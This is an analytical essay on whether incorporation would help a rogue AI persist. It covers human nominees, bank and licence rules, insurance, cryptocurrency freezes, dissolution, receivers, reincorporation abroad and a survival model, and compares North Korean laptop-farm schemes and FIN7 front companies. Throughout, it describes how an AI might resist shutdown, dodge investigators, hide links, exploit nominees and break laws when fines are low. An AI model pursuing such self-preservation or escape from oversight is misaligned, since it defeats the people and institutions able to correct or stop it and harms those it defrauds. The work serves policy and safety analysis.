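Suppose Larkspur pays $1,500 a year to insure a warehouse, and a fire does $400,000 of damage. The insurer might pay a small claim after seeing a few photographs, but it will investigate one for $400,000. The policy will normally require Larkspur to cooperate, and Hale may have to answer questions under oath. If he admits that he has never made a decision about the business, the insurer will say that it would never have covered a company run by an AI that nobody controls. If a court agrees, Larkspur gets back its $1,500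 premium but nothing for the warehouse.

Larkspur would have a defence if the application never asked who really made the decisions. American courts generally expect applicants to answer an insurer's questions truthfully, but not to volunteer information the insurer didn't request. But if the application asked for the name of the person in day-to-day control, Hale would have to lie or lose the policy.

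Property policies commonly promise to pay a mortgage lender even when the owner's misconduct has voided the owner's cover. So a policy can help Larkspur buy a building with a mortgage, even if the insurer would never pay Larkspur itself. That may be enough for an AI that mainly wants the building.

Ant's new account comes with something like insurance for the business that uses an AI agent. PYMNTS reports that Ant covers all losses when someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. The guarantee seems unlikely to apply to a rogue AI, because no one is giving it instructions.

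An account-only agent can insure itself only by saving. It would need $400,000 in reserve to be sure of replacing the warehouse. If it runs on 30 cheap servers, losing one costs very little, so it may not need insurance. Most landlords wouldn't accept its savings in place of insurance, though they might accept a very large deposit.

### Licences

Some licences need little more than a form and a fee. Many American cities require every business to have a general licence and ask for its name, address and trade. An AI with a company could get many such permits without human help, much as Mona got one for the Stockholm café's outdoor seating.

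Some licences depend on particular people. A pharmacy generally has to name a licensed pharmacist who is responsible for it, and no state will license an AI as a pharmacist, even if it knows more about drugs than any human one. Many states won't license a building contractor unless somebody in the firm has passed an exam, and securities firms need qualified managers. Applicants for a licence to sell alcohol often have to give fingerprints.

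Firms that transfer money for customers must register with FinCEN by filing a free form, and FinCEN doesn't treat registration as a sign that a firm is trustworthy. Nearly every state also requires a licence, and state officials examine the firm's finances and the backgrounds of its executives and main owners. Larkspur could probably register within a day, but the licences would take months, and officials would examine Hale's past during that time.

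Larkspur could hire a pharmacist, which gives a company an advantage over a lone human helper like Hale, who can't become one. An honest pharmacist might take the job without knowing that an AI made the business decisions. But she would have a career to protect and a legal duty to pay attention to how the pharmacy operates. If she noticed something strange and resigned, Larkspur would have to replace her or stop dispensing.

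An account-only agent could pay someone to buy a firm that already has a licence, along with its staff, bank account and credit record. But regulators commonly have to approve a new controlling owner of a licensed financial firm, and rules on alcohol licences often work the same way. Hale would face much the same questions as a new applicant, including where he got the money. If he hid the real buyer, he could lose the licence and might be prosecuted. The purchase is easier in trades where officials don't vet owners, but a new company could often get its own licence in those trades.

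Many rogue AIs would never need a restricted licence, because renting servers, writing software and selling things online usually require at most a general business licence. Restricted licences matter for an AI that wants to hold other people's money, dispense medicine or put up buildings, and those businesses are regularly inspected.

### Company or human?

Separating the company from the human changes the comparison. Mr Hale could open a business account, borrow, buy insurance and apply for most licences in his own name, as sole traders do. The "company alone" column assumes that Larkspur has no human owner or manager and answers questions truthfully.

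| | Hale without a company | Company alone | Company with Hale | Substitute for an account-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Yes | No, because nobody passes the control test | Yes, often within days | Stablecoins, for sellers who accept them |
| Credit | Yes, on his own record | Small supplier credit, and perhaps loans against property it owns | Supplier credit within months, and loans if he guarantees them | Loans smaller than the coins it deposits |
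| Insurance | Yes | Perhaps a basic policy, with large claims in doubt | A basic policy at once, with large claims in doubt if he only follows orders | Savings |
| Licences | Yes, if he qualifies | Those that need only a form and a fee | Restricted ones too, if he or an employee qualifies | A licensed firm that Hale buys, if regulators approve him |

Bank accounts, credit, insurance and most licences don't strictly require a company, though a few licences, such as bank charters, are issued only to companies. Bank accounts and restricted licences depend on a credible human, because federal rules or state officials require one. Insurance is easier to buy without a credible human, but it depends on a human whose answers will hold up under investigation.

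Credit is the one area where the company becomes more useful over time. At first Larkspur borrows on Hale's personal credit, so an AI with Hale and no company would do about as well. After several years of prompt payments, Larkspur would have its own credit record, which it would keep if someone else replaced Hale, whereas Hale's personal credit history would leave with him.

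## Is a company harder to shut down than wallets and accounts?

A company's credit record takes years to build, so it is only useful if the company lasts. Legally, a company can exist forever. Forcing one to close usually takes a court case, whereas a bank can close an account in a day and the issuer of a digital coin can freeze it in minutes. But officials can often seize a company's assets long before they can close the company, and its registration helps them find those assets.

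### Closing an account

A provider can normally close an account without going to court, because its terms of service reserve that right. If Dana's email provider suspects that software is using her account, it can lock the account the same day. Dana can ask for the account back and prove who she is, but the agent can't do that without her help.

Banks can generally drop customers they no longer want. If a bank reports a customer's payments to FinCEN as suspicious, federal law forbids the bank from telling the customer, so the agent may never learn what exposed it.

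Larkspur's bank and server host can close its accounts on much the same terms as they could close Dana's. But Larkspur would still have its tax number, state filing and trading history, so Mr Hale could take the same papers, and the balance, to another bank.

### Freezing and seizing coins

Nobody can close a self-held wallet, because it is only a secret number. But issuers can freeze dollar-pegged coins, and they did so quickly after a theft this autumn.

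On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main sweep, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Circle, which issues USDC, froze $823 million three minutes later. TRM Labs estimates that about $2.7 billion has been frozen so far, in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), while Binance put the total at roughly $3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

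The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them. They had also converted about $175 million of the stolen assets into bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). On 7 November the bitcoin and the main holdings of ether were still where the thieves had put them. Such coins are safe to hold but harder to spend while tracing firms are watching them.

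Some networks can move coins without the holder's key. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can change the network's software. On 30 October the council temporarily changed the software to take 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from an address linked to the theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news item with a human editor. At prices three days later, that was about $31 million.

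An AI with only wallets and accounts can hold USDC, the usual currency for x402 payments, but Circle can freeze it. The AI could avoid that risk by holding bitcoin, though bitcoin's price is volatile and fewer sellers accept it. Small sums get much less attention than Binance's billions, however, and an issuer has no reason to freeze a wallet holding $20,000 until somebody identifies it as belonging to a rogue AI.

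Governments can seize coins that have no issuer if they get the private key. With a human thief, that usually means searching a laptop or persuading the suspect to cooperate. An AI has to keep its key where its software can use it, often on a rented server that the hosting company physically controls. Investigators with a warrant might copy the key from that server without the AI noticing. Storing the key on more servers makes the AI less likely to lose it, but also gives investigators more places to find it.

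### Ending a company

The simplest way for a company to end is neglect. States commonly dissolve companies, without a lawsuit, for failing to pay annual fees, file reports or keep a registered agent. An AI would probably pay the fees on time. It is more likely to have trouble keeping a registered agent, because a firm that grows suspicious of Larkspur can resign, leaving Larkspur a limited time to find another.

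Even if a company's paperwork is in order, a state's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve it for committing fraud or abusing its powers. The registered agent receives the legal papers, the company typically has about three weeks to answer, and it can appeal if it loses. A contested case can easily take a year, but how well this process protects the company depends on its lawyer.

Officials who want to stop a fraud quickly go after the property instead. A judge can issue a warrant to seize the money in a bank account. In urgent cases, a judge can also act before the company hears about the case, freezing everything it owns and appointing a receiver to run it and look after its property on the court's behalf.

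A receiver would probably be a greater threat to a rogue AI than dissolution. If Larkspur rents the AI's servers, the receiver can act for Larkspur in dealing with the host. The host could hand over copies of the disks and then switch the machines off. If one of those disks held a wallet key, the receiver might also get the coins.

Sanctions are faster still, because the US Treasury can block a foreign company's property without a court order or a warning. American banks and businesses must then stop dealing with the company. The block automatically covers any company that the sanctioned one owns at least half of. The main sanctions law covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it applies more readily to a company registered abroad than to Larkspur. The Treasury can also list wallet addresses, which stops law-abiding firms from accepting coins from those wallets but does not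 stop the wallets from working.

| | Borrowed account | Self-held wallet | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The provider | The issuer of some coins, or anyone who gets the key | Courts and officials where it is registered, and courts wherever it owns something |
| Is a court needed first? | Usually not | Not for an issuer's freeze | Usually, to dissolve a company that keeps its paperwork in order |
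| Warning | Often none | None | Formal notice before dissolution, but perhaps none before an asset freeze |
| Typical speed | Hours or days | Minutes, in an emergency | Hours or days for an asset freeze; months or years for a contested dissolution |
| What the AI can replace it with | Another person's account | A new wallet, at no cost | A new company, with no history |

### What registration gives investigators

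Larkspur's name can lead an investigator to several records. The state lists its registered agent, the bank has a copy of Mr Hale's identification, the IRS lists him as the responsible party, and the county has any deed. Each record can lead to the next. With only a wallet address, an investigator can follow payments on a public ledger, sometimes for years, but the ledger doesn't include names or street addresses.

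Registering far away does not remove all of this. LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that US states require a company from elsewhere to identify itself, appoint a local agent to receive legal papers and pay fees before doing business there. The same rules apply whether the company comes from Nevada or another country. A government can also seize whatever the company keeps within its borders.

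LoPucki, a law professor, is much less hopeful about finding out who controls a company, and thinks American governments can't do it for the companies they register. In six of eight foreign jurisdictions that LoPucki surveyed, the government could see who owned a company, and in three of those the public could too. But, as with the reports on home purchases, even a perfect ownership record would lead investigators to Mr Hale and not to the software.

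### Moving to another jurisdiction

LoPucki argues that companies run by algorithms would be hard to police because they can leave. The software can copy itself abroad in moments, the company can move its property, and the company can change where it is registered. LoPucki describes four ways to do the last of these, none of which requires moving an office or a machine:

- **Sale of assets.** The company sets up a second company in the new place, transfers everything to it and dissolves itself. The move may appear in no public record.
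- **Merger.** The company sets up a second company in the new place and merges into it, if the law in both places allows this.
- **Conversion.** The company files to become a company of the new place and carries on as the same legal entity.
- **Domestication.** Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States register there and still exist under its old law. If either home turns hostile, the company can give that one up.

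In LoPucki's survey, six of the eight jurisdictions let companies both enter and leave by at least one of the first three methods, while China and Japan allowed none. The survey is a rough guide because LoPucki inferred the answer for one of the six, a free zone in the United Arab Emirates, from the absence of a prohibition, and British rules have changed since the UK left the European Union. The argument doesn't depend on a precise count, though, because a company needs only one place willing to take it.

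A company could defeat a dissolution case by moving its registration to another state, since an American court generally can't dissolve a company registered outside its own state. Some places, including California, apply their own rules to companies that are registered elsewhere but based mainly there. LoPucki expects this to make little difference to an AI, because such rules mostly concern shareholders' meetings and directors' elections, which don't matter in a company where software makes every decision.

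Changing registration does not erase a company's debts, however. A converted company is still the same company, and the company that survives a merger inherits the other's debts. A sale of assets can leave the debts with an empty shell, but American courts can undo a transfer meant to keep property from creditors.

Reincorporating abroad also doesn't move the company's property. If Larkspur becomes a Cayman company, its warehouse stays in Ohio, where a court can still seize it. Larkspur could wire its bank balance abroad, unless the bank or a judge has already blocked the transfer. The AI could move the company's cryptocurrency in minutes, but it could do that without a company. Reincorporating helps least with assets that only a legal person can own, such as land and long leases, which are much of the reason for having a company.

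LoPucki's argument also assumes that governments will not manage to find and destroy the software directly. If they did, it would matter much less where the company was registered. LoPucki acknowledges that they might succeed, but sets the question aside as one about technology.

### Thousands of companies

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a scenario from Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. In it, software runs thousands of companies that are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. The Marshall Islands already registers blockchain organisations as companies. When a regulator goes after one company, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold it.

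Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person floods a computer network with fake identities. In the scenario, though, every identity is a real company with the right to sue.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that such a company would break a rule whenever it expected to gain more than it would lose in fines, since nobody in it can be sent to prison. Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million and carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company seeking only profit breaks the rule. If it keeps only $200,000 where courts can seize it, its expected loss falls to $20,000. Human owners can also limit their losses by using a company with few assets, but they risk going to prison for it.

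The scenario is a thought experiment, and several of its steps would be expensive. A lawyer must sign each company's court filings and can face penalties for frivolous ones. At an assumed $10,000 a case, a thousand challenges would cost $10 million. Judges can combine cases that raise the same question, and in an emergency they can freeze the property before anyone can move it.

Replacements would also be less useful than the companies they replaced. If regulators dissolve 50 companies a month and the AI registers 100, the number of companies keeps growing. But each new company starts without a bank account, a credit record or a lease, and a bank will want to identify a human before opening an account for it. A company that the AI treats as disposable won't last long enough to borrow on its own record.

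To address these weaknesses, they propose requiring every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, and creating a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor. They also suggest that international anti-money-laundering standards could cut off companies without such a person from banks. They have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from renting themselves out as the accountable human. The second gap is serious because Mr Hale is one of those people.

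A victim who can't collect from any of the companies may be able to sue a human instead, most likely the rogue AI's developer. Since January, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. A lawsuit might compensate the victim, but it would not shut down the AI or its companies.

### Is dissolution an off-switch?

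In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that an AI whose only legal personality is a company already has an off-switch. They are answering critics, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who fear that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to justify switching them off. No state can revoke the basic rights of natural persons, such as human beings, but a company exists only because a state created it, so they say the state can also dissolve it.

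This is a convincing answer to the critics, because Larkspur has no right to life that a judge would have to weigh against public safety. But Alexander and Simon are asking whether the law would prevent people from shutting an AI down, which is a much easier question than whether anyone could do it. They themselves expect a rogue AI that resists to be harder to switch off than a cooperative AI with rights, even if shutting down the rogue one requires no legal paperwork.

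Dissolving Larkspur doesn't by itself stop any software. Suppose the AI runs on thirty servers, ten leased in Larkspur's name and twenty that it pays for from its own wallets. Whoever winds up Larkspur's affairs can cancel the ten leases, but the other twenty servers keep running and the AI keeps its wallets. It loses the company's property, contracts and bank account, and becomes an account-only agent again, as it was before it had a company.

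The switch would work much better against an AI that had put everything into the company. If Larkspur owned the $40 million of chips from the earlier example and the AI ran only on those, a receiver could have the data centre turn them off. The AIs that gain the most from a company would usually also lose the most if the company were shut down.

To shut these companies down, an official also has to know that Larkspur belongs to a rogue AI, and which other companies do. The official then has to persuade the right government to act, which for the companies in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario is the Marshall Islands. Even where a state has discretion to dissolve a company, the company can usually contest the decision in court. Delaware's draft bill would improve on ordinary law here, since it requires an owner who can terminate the AI agent itself.

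Alexander and Simon use "off-switch" for something that pauses an AI and saves its state so it can restart, and "kill-switch" for something that destroys it. Dissolving a company is, as they say, the equivalent of a kill-switch for the company, but it neither pauses nor destroys the AI.

Putting pressure on Mr Hale may be a better way to shut the company down than using the state's power to dissolve it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the responsibility of companies ultimately rests on identifiable humans, and that personhood matters mostly because others can enforce consequences against whoever has it. Police can threaten Mr Hale with prison, which they can't do to software. He might then use his powers as manager to close everything in an afternoon, without a court having to dissolve the company, and hand over his messages with the AI. A zero-member LLC has nobody to threaten,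 so it is harder to shut down than an ordinary company, provided that its existence survives the legal challenge Bayern's critics expect.

### A rough model of survival

An AI can survive losing any particular account or company, as long as it doesn't lose them all. A small model shows what determines whether it loses them all. Its inputs are all illustrative assumptions, because nobody has data on how long a rogue AI's accounts or companies would last.

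Suppose one agent has ten accounts, each with a 0.3 chance of closing in any month, and another has three companies, each with a 0.02 chance of ending in any month. If the closures are independent, the chance of losing all ten accounts in the same month is 0.3^10, or about 0.000006, and the chance of losing all three companies is 0.02^3, or 0.000008. The two agents are therefore about equally unlikely to lose everything at once, even though each account is much more likely to close than each company.

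This assumes the agent replaces whatever it loses before the next month begins. Over two years, the agent with accounts would have to find about 72 new ones, while the agent with companies would need one or two. If neither could replace anything, the chance that at least one of the ten accounts would still be open after 24 months is about 0.2%, compared with about 94% for at least one of the three companies. So a company helps most when replacements are hard to get, for example if providers get better at spotting stolen identities.

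The bigger problem is that closures are rarely independent. The agent may pay for all its accounts from one wallet, or Mr Hale may have signed for all three companies. An investigator who finds the shared link can find everything connected to it. If q is the chance that an investigator finds the link in a given month, the agent's chance of lasting 24 months is about (1 − q)^24.

| Assumptions | Chance of losing everything in a month | Chance of lasting 24 months |
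|---|---|---|
| Ten accounts, no shared link | 0.000006 | More than 99.9% |
| Three companies, no shared link | 0.000008 | More than 99.9% |
| Either, with a shared link found with chance 0.02 a month | 0.02 | 62% |
| Either, with a shared link found with chance 0.05 a month | 0.05 | 29% |
| Accounts and companies together, with two separate links of 0.02, either of which exposes everything | 0.04 | 38% |

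If an agent's accounts share a link, having a hundred of them instead of ten hardly helps it last longer. Cutting the monthly chance of discovery from 2% to 1% would raise its chance of lasting two years from 62% to 79%, which no number of extra accounts could do.

The last row counts most against the idea that a company makes an AI harder to shut down. If an agent's accounts already have a weak link, registering a company can add a second, because the company comes with a human, a bank file and a registered agent. The agent's chance of lasting then falls from 62% to 38%. It could avoid this by keeping the company entirely separate from its wallets and accounts, but then it couldn't easily use the company to pay for anything the accounts need.

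Hiring more humans doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three people each hold one company, all know about the whole operation, and each has a 2% chance of telling the police in any given month. The chance that nobody tells the police for two years is 0.98^72, or about 23%.

The model assumes that the AI loses an account or company as soon as it is discovered. This is reasonable for accounts, since providers can close them as soon as they know, but companies can last longer. Officials who discover all three companies might still need a year to dissolve them, and the AI could use that time to move any property that hadn't been frozen. How much the delay helps the AI depends on whether a judge freezes the property on the first day.

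## Why do criminals with cryptocurrency and stolen identities still form companies?

Criminals with stolen identities and cryptocurrency have roughly the resources of an account-only agent, and some of them set up companies anyway. In the cases below, they used companies to pass as ordinary suppliers, collect money from other businesses, and hire people who might have refused to work for a gang. They rarely seem to have wanted a company in order to own things. In at least one case a company name was enough, with no sign that anyone had registered it.

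### North Korean remote workers

US sanctions cut North Korea off from American business. North Korea has sent thousands of software workers abroad, many to China, to earn money for its government by taking remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. These workers are probably the closest human counterpart to a rogue AI, because they are skilled, work through a screen, and can't lawfully take the jobs under their own names.

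They also can't collect the laptop that a new employer sends, so a helper in the United States receives it and keeps it running at home, and the worker controls it from abroad. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

Kejia Wang, an American living in New Jersey, ran part of one of these schemes. Justice Department prosecutors say in the charging document, *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, that the manager of an IT company based in North Korea told Wang in 2021 to form a US company and open financial accounts for it. Wang registered Hopana Tech LLC in January 2021 and Tony WKJ LLC in February 2022. Another New Jersey man, Zhenxing Wang, founded Independent Lab LLC. All three companies claimed to develop software, but none did.

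Front companies made North Korean tech workers look like staff of an American firm. Michael Barnhart, an investigator quoted in CyberScoop's *US nationals sentenced for aiding North Korea’s tech worker scheme*, says that combining a front company with a US person and a US address let the workers pass as domestic without raising suspicion when they were hired.

The companies also collected money from deceived employers. Three accounts in the names of Hopana Tech and Tony WKJ took in about $2.45 million, roughly half of the $5 million or more that the scheme earned. Much of it then went to other companies. Prosecutors list twelve transfers out of Hopana Tech's bank account. Ten, totaling about $286,000, went to firms in China with names like Shenyang Deep Technology, and the other two, totaling $90,000, went to a man in the group.

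A company could also make an odd payment easier to explain. In September 2023 an employee of a payment firm asked why another business had paid Tony WKJ on behalf of Wandee C., and Wang falsely replied that Wandee C. was a Tony WKJ engineer on loan to that business. The account went on receiving deposits for almost eleven months. Dana, who lends her account to the agent in the earlier examples, would find it much harder to give a bank an ordinary reason for receiving a stranger's salary.

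The scheme didn't always need the companies, though. Prosecutors describe four of the jobs in detail, and none of the roughly $408,000 in wages from them went through the New Jersey companies. Three of the employers paid into accounts that the group controlled at money transfer services, with no company mentioned. The fourth paid into an account held on behalf of a consultancy with a foreign name. Other employers paid about $238,000 into Wang's personal account.

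According to the charging document, Wang opened an account in the name of Tony WKJ LLC in April 2021, almost ten months before registering a company of that name. By November 2021, about $201,000 had gone from the account to a trading company in Dubai, so if the dates are right, the account was used to move money before the LLC existed.

The charging document mentions no building, loan or insurance policy in the name of either of Wang's companies. This group mainly used the companies for business accounts, which are only one of the things a company might give a rogue AI.

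Hopana Tech lasted about three years and nine months. In October 2024 federal agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, while the FBI seized the companies' websites, according to the Justice Department. In June 2025 the government seized 29 financial accounts, which held only tens of thousands of dollars because most of the money was already gone. Officials targeted the machines, websites, accounts and people, and had little reason to dissolve the companies.

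The charging document doesn't describe how investigators first found the scheme, but the scheme's parts were easy to connect. Wang listed his home address as the main place of business for both his companies. Between June 2022 and June 2024, 117 packages from defrauded employers arrived at the same house, addressed to dozens of different people. Shared links like this address caused most of the damage in the earlier model of survival, and here the company filings were part of the link.

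### Helpers with and without a company

Two smaller cases allow a rough comparison. Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm in Nashville, and prosecutors mention no company. Erick Prince, of New York, used his firm, Taggcar Inc., to supply American businesses with IT workers he knew were overseas and using false identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, published in May 2026, gives the totals for both cases, and the monthly figures and percentages are calculated from them.

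| | Knoot | Prince | Kejia and Zhenxing Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None mentioned | Taggcar Inc. | Hopana Tech, Tony WKJ, Independent Lab |
| How long the scheme ran | About 13 months | About 50 months | Up to 45 months |
| Employers deceived | At least 4 | More than 64 | More than 100 |
| Money earned | More than $250,000 | More than $943,000 | More than $5 million |
| Money earned per month | About $19,000 | About $19,000 | About $110,000 |
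| Paid to American helpers | $15,100 (6%) | $89,000 to Prince (9%) | $696,000 to six people (14%) |

Prince's scheme earned no more per month than Knoot's, but it lasted almost four times as long and reached many more employers. This is consistent with a company making the workers easier to place and harder to notice. However, Prince also had partners, so the totals are not his alone, and Knoot's operation ended when the FBI searched his home, which a company would not have prevented. The Wangs' far larger income probably came more from having six helpers and hundreds of laptops than from having three LLCs. Groups that plan to run for years may also be more likely to register a company, so the company may reflect their ambition rather than cause their success.

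Helpers kept between 6% and 14% of the money, so a real person and an American address were cheap. Helpers may charge more now that Knoot and Prince have each been sentenced to 18 months in prison and Kejia Wang to nine years.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices. Much of the indictment concerns Trey Nolte, an uncharged American who prosecutors say ran a shell company for the scheme. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group allegedly earned more than $3 million from about 70 American companies between 2019 and 2026. That would make it the longest-running of these schemes, though prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations in court.

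North Korea's government seems to think companies are worth the trouble. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned an office, created by the North Korean defence ministry, that set up front companies for the IT worker schemes, according to CyberScoop. An indictment from December 2024 accuses 14 North Koreans of earning $88 million over six years, and SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says* reports that they operated under North Korean-controlled firms, including Yanbian Silverstar in China. Those firms also gave the people in charge a way to run a large workforce, which did not require fooling an American bank.

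### FIN7's fake security firms

FIN7, a hacking group, stole more than 20 million payment card records from American businesses, including the restaurant chains Chipotle and Arby's. It sold many of the records on underground marketplaces, where sellers don't need company papers. It still created at least two fake cybersecurity firms to recruit workers.

Security companies often do penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. The work looks a lot like a real attack to the person doing it. FIN7's first known front, Combi Security, presented itself as a penetration-testing company in Russia and Israel and recruited programmers to test clients' networks, according to the indictment quoted by SC Magazine, but those clients were FIN7's victims.

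Fedir Hladyr, who became FIN7's systems administrator, joined through Combi and admitted that he quickly realised it was part of a criminal enterprise, according to the Justice Department's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years*. He stayed anyway. By then the group had more than 70 people, organised into business units and teams. Another member, Andrii Kolpakov, told the court that he had answered an advertisement for what he thought was a legitimate job at Combi, as The Record reports. He was in the group by April 2016. Arrests and unsealed indictments exposed Combi in 2018, and the publicity put an end to it, so if Kolpakov is right, it was hiring for two years or more.

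In 2021 FIN7 created another company, Bastion Secure, which offered IT specialists in former Soviet countries between $800 and $1,200 a month. By then the group was moving into ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* explains that an accomplice who understands the crime expects a share of ransoms worth millions, while an employee who doesn't will take an ordinary salary. A 5% share of one $2 million ransom, for example, would be $100,000, or almost seven years' pay at Bastion's top rate.

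Bastion lasted only months. One of its recruits was a source for Gemini Advisory, a security research firm. The source noticed nothing criminal during the interviews, but Bastion then assigned them a "client" network to examine, with no legal paperwork and with tools designed to avoid detection. Gemini's analysts recognised the tools as FIN7's. Deceived employees cost less than accomplices, but any of them might report what they see.

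Bastion Secure may never have been a legal entity. Its website was largely copied from a real firm's site. It claimed an office in Hong Kong, but the company register there had no business of that name. It also gave an address in a Moscow tower, but the tower's managers had never had such a tenant. Bastion asked the source to sign a contract and a confidentiality agreement, neither of which it could enforce if it did not legally exist.

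FIN7 deceived job applicants without registering a company, which weakens the case for incorporation as a way to get workers. A rogue AI with only wallets and accounts could do the same. Registration would matter more to applicants who checked the register or needed payslips and accident insurance, but FIN7 apparently found enough people who didn't require a registered employer.

### Earning without a company

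Some groups make large sums without a company. In a case that prosecutors in Georgia brought in 2025, two North Korean workers used stolen and false identities to get jobs at a blockchain firm in Atlanta and a token company in Serbia. Once their employers trusted them with code and cryptocurrency, they took coins then worth about $175,000 and $740,000. The Justice Department says they sent the coins through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's coins to hide their origin, and then to exchange accounts that members of the group had opened with fraudulent Malaysian documents.

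Neither theft of this kind nor a ransom paid in cryptocurrency requires an invoice, employment record or business account. The Wangs' scheme was different because an employer paying a salary wants a payee that fits its records, and its bank may ask questions. A robbed company has no choice about where the coins go, and a ransomware victim has very little. So an AI living on theft and ransoms would have less use for a company, at least as a way of getting paid, than one selling software.

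Criminals run into difficulty again when they want to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians, Vitold Obertas and Ilya Boykov, for laundering cryptocurrency that North Korean workers in Russia had earned. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that each allegedly handled about $3.5 million for Amnokgang, a North Korean shell company. The workers had already been paid in cryptocurrency, but the group still relied on people who could exchange it. In the Georgia case, the thieves cashed out through a handful of accounts under false names. Neither method required the criminals themselves to form a company in the United States.

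Spending the money on something lasting is harder, but human criminals, unlike an AI, are legal persons wherever they go and can own property themselves. A hacker with $2 million can buy a flat in his own name in a country that won't arrest him, or use a company or a relative to hide the purchase. North Korea has even less need of a company, since it is a state and can own whatever it likes at home. Criminals who do without companies are therefore poor evidence that an AI, which can't hold title itself, could buy land without one.

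### How far the comparison goes

All of these cases became public because somebody caught the people involved. The cases would not include a scheme whose company protected it from detection, or one that stayed small and used only borrowed accounts. They are therefore evidence of what criminals use companies for, but not of how much safer a company makes them.

Kejia Wang signed company filings, opened accounts, received parcels and flew to China twice in 2023 to meet the people he worked for. An AI can do none of that, but the North Koreans can't do most of it in the United States either, so they hire people who can. According to Greig, the FBI warned in October that they were paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, take urine tests and give fingerprints. The cost is modest, with Wang paying one laptop host about $1,700 a month and another about $3,000.

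Better software has not removed the need for these people. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell that used AI in job interviews but still depended on a laptop farm in the United States.

A criminal group that can't sue can use surveillance and threats to make people keep their promises. North Korean delegations abroad have leaders who watch the workers and check that they meet their earnings targets. According to the FBI, workers caught by an employer have threatened violence to get paid, and helpers have made threats in person. A rogue AI has no police state behind it and doesn't hold its employees' families hostage. It could try to hire someone to make threats, but it would then depend on that person too. The right to sue might therefore be more useful to an AI than to a gang.

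An AI can't go to prison, but the threat of prison doesn't always stop human criminals. The Justice Department found that FIN7's members kept attacking American businesses even though they knew the police had arrested some of their colleagues. The managers of the worker schemes are mostly out of reach. When the two Wangs were sentenced to prison, the other eight people indicted over their scheme were still at large, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026).

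A rogue AI would be in much the same position as those eight, and Mr Hale, the nominee who signs for Larkspur LLC, would be in Kejia Wang's. In both cases, the helper has reason to fear prison. But Wang kept going for more than three years and pleaded guilty only after the searches, which suggests that some helpers are more loyal, or more reckless, than a cautious AI would have reason to assume.

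North Korea is short of workers. The FBI says that North Korean workers increasingly win jobs and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. An AI that could do the work itself could run a hundred copies, paying only for computing power. It would then be short of identities, laptops and people to host the laptops.

A company helps with that shortage. An employee needs a name, a tax record and usually a laptop, but a software supplier can sell under one name and through one account, however many engineers it has, even if it has none. Larkspur would not have to invent a Wandee C. It could sell finished code to customers who never ask who wrote it, with Hale's real name on the bank's forms. North Korea's workers have to lie about who they are because sanctions would cost them the sale if they told the truth. An AI selling decent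 software through Larkspur would have far less to lie about, so it might get more out of a company than the North Koreans do.

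## Why do researchers disagree about how much incorporation matters?

Nobody has seen a rogue AI run a company, so researchers argue from law, theory and comparisons with human criminals. They also ask different questions. LoPucki mostly compares a company run by software with one run by people, and finds the software-run company much more dangerous. Bayern asks what an AI could do with its own company that it couldn't do with one helpful human, and finds little. Arbel and colleagues ask whether courts could control AI agents better if the agents worked through companies, and think courts could.

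### The case for a major change

LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, because that is where they have the biggest advantage over companies run by people, who risk prison. Having nobody in charge gives a bike rental firm little advantage, because software that can manage the firm would serve a human owner just as well.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $200,000 and has a 10% chance of ending in a $500,000 fine and a prison term. The expected fine is $50,000. If the person running the fraud would accept the prison term only for $2 million, the expected cost of prison is another $200,000, and the fraud isn't worth committing. A company with nobody to imprison would come out $150,000 ahead on average.

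LoPucki adds that software may feel nothing for the people it harms, so it can consider acts that even a callous human would refuse. Police can't jail it and relatives can't shame it. It can also copy itself to run each new company, while a human has to find other people to trust or run every company personally, which gives a court grounds to treat them all as one. Running copies in several jurisdictions also spreads the risk of a change in the law. If ten jurisdictions were each independently 90% likely to ban such companies, the chance that at least one would still allow them would be about 65%.

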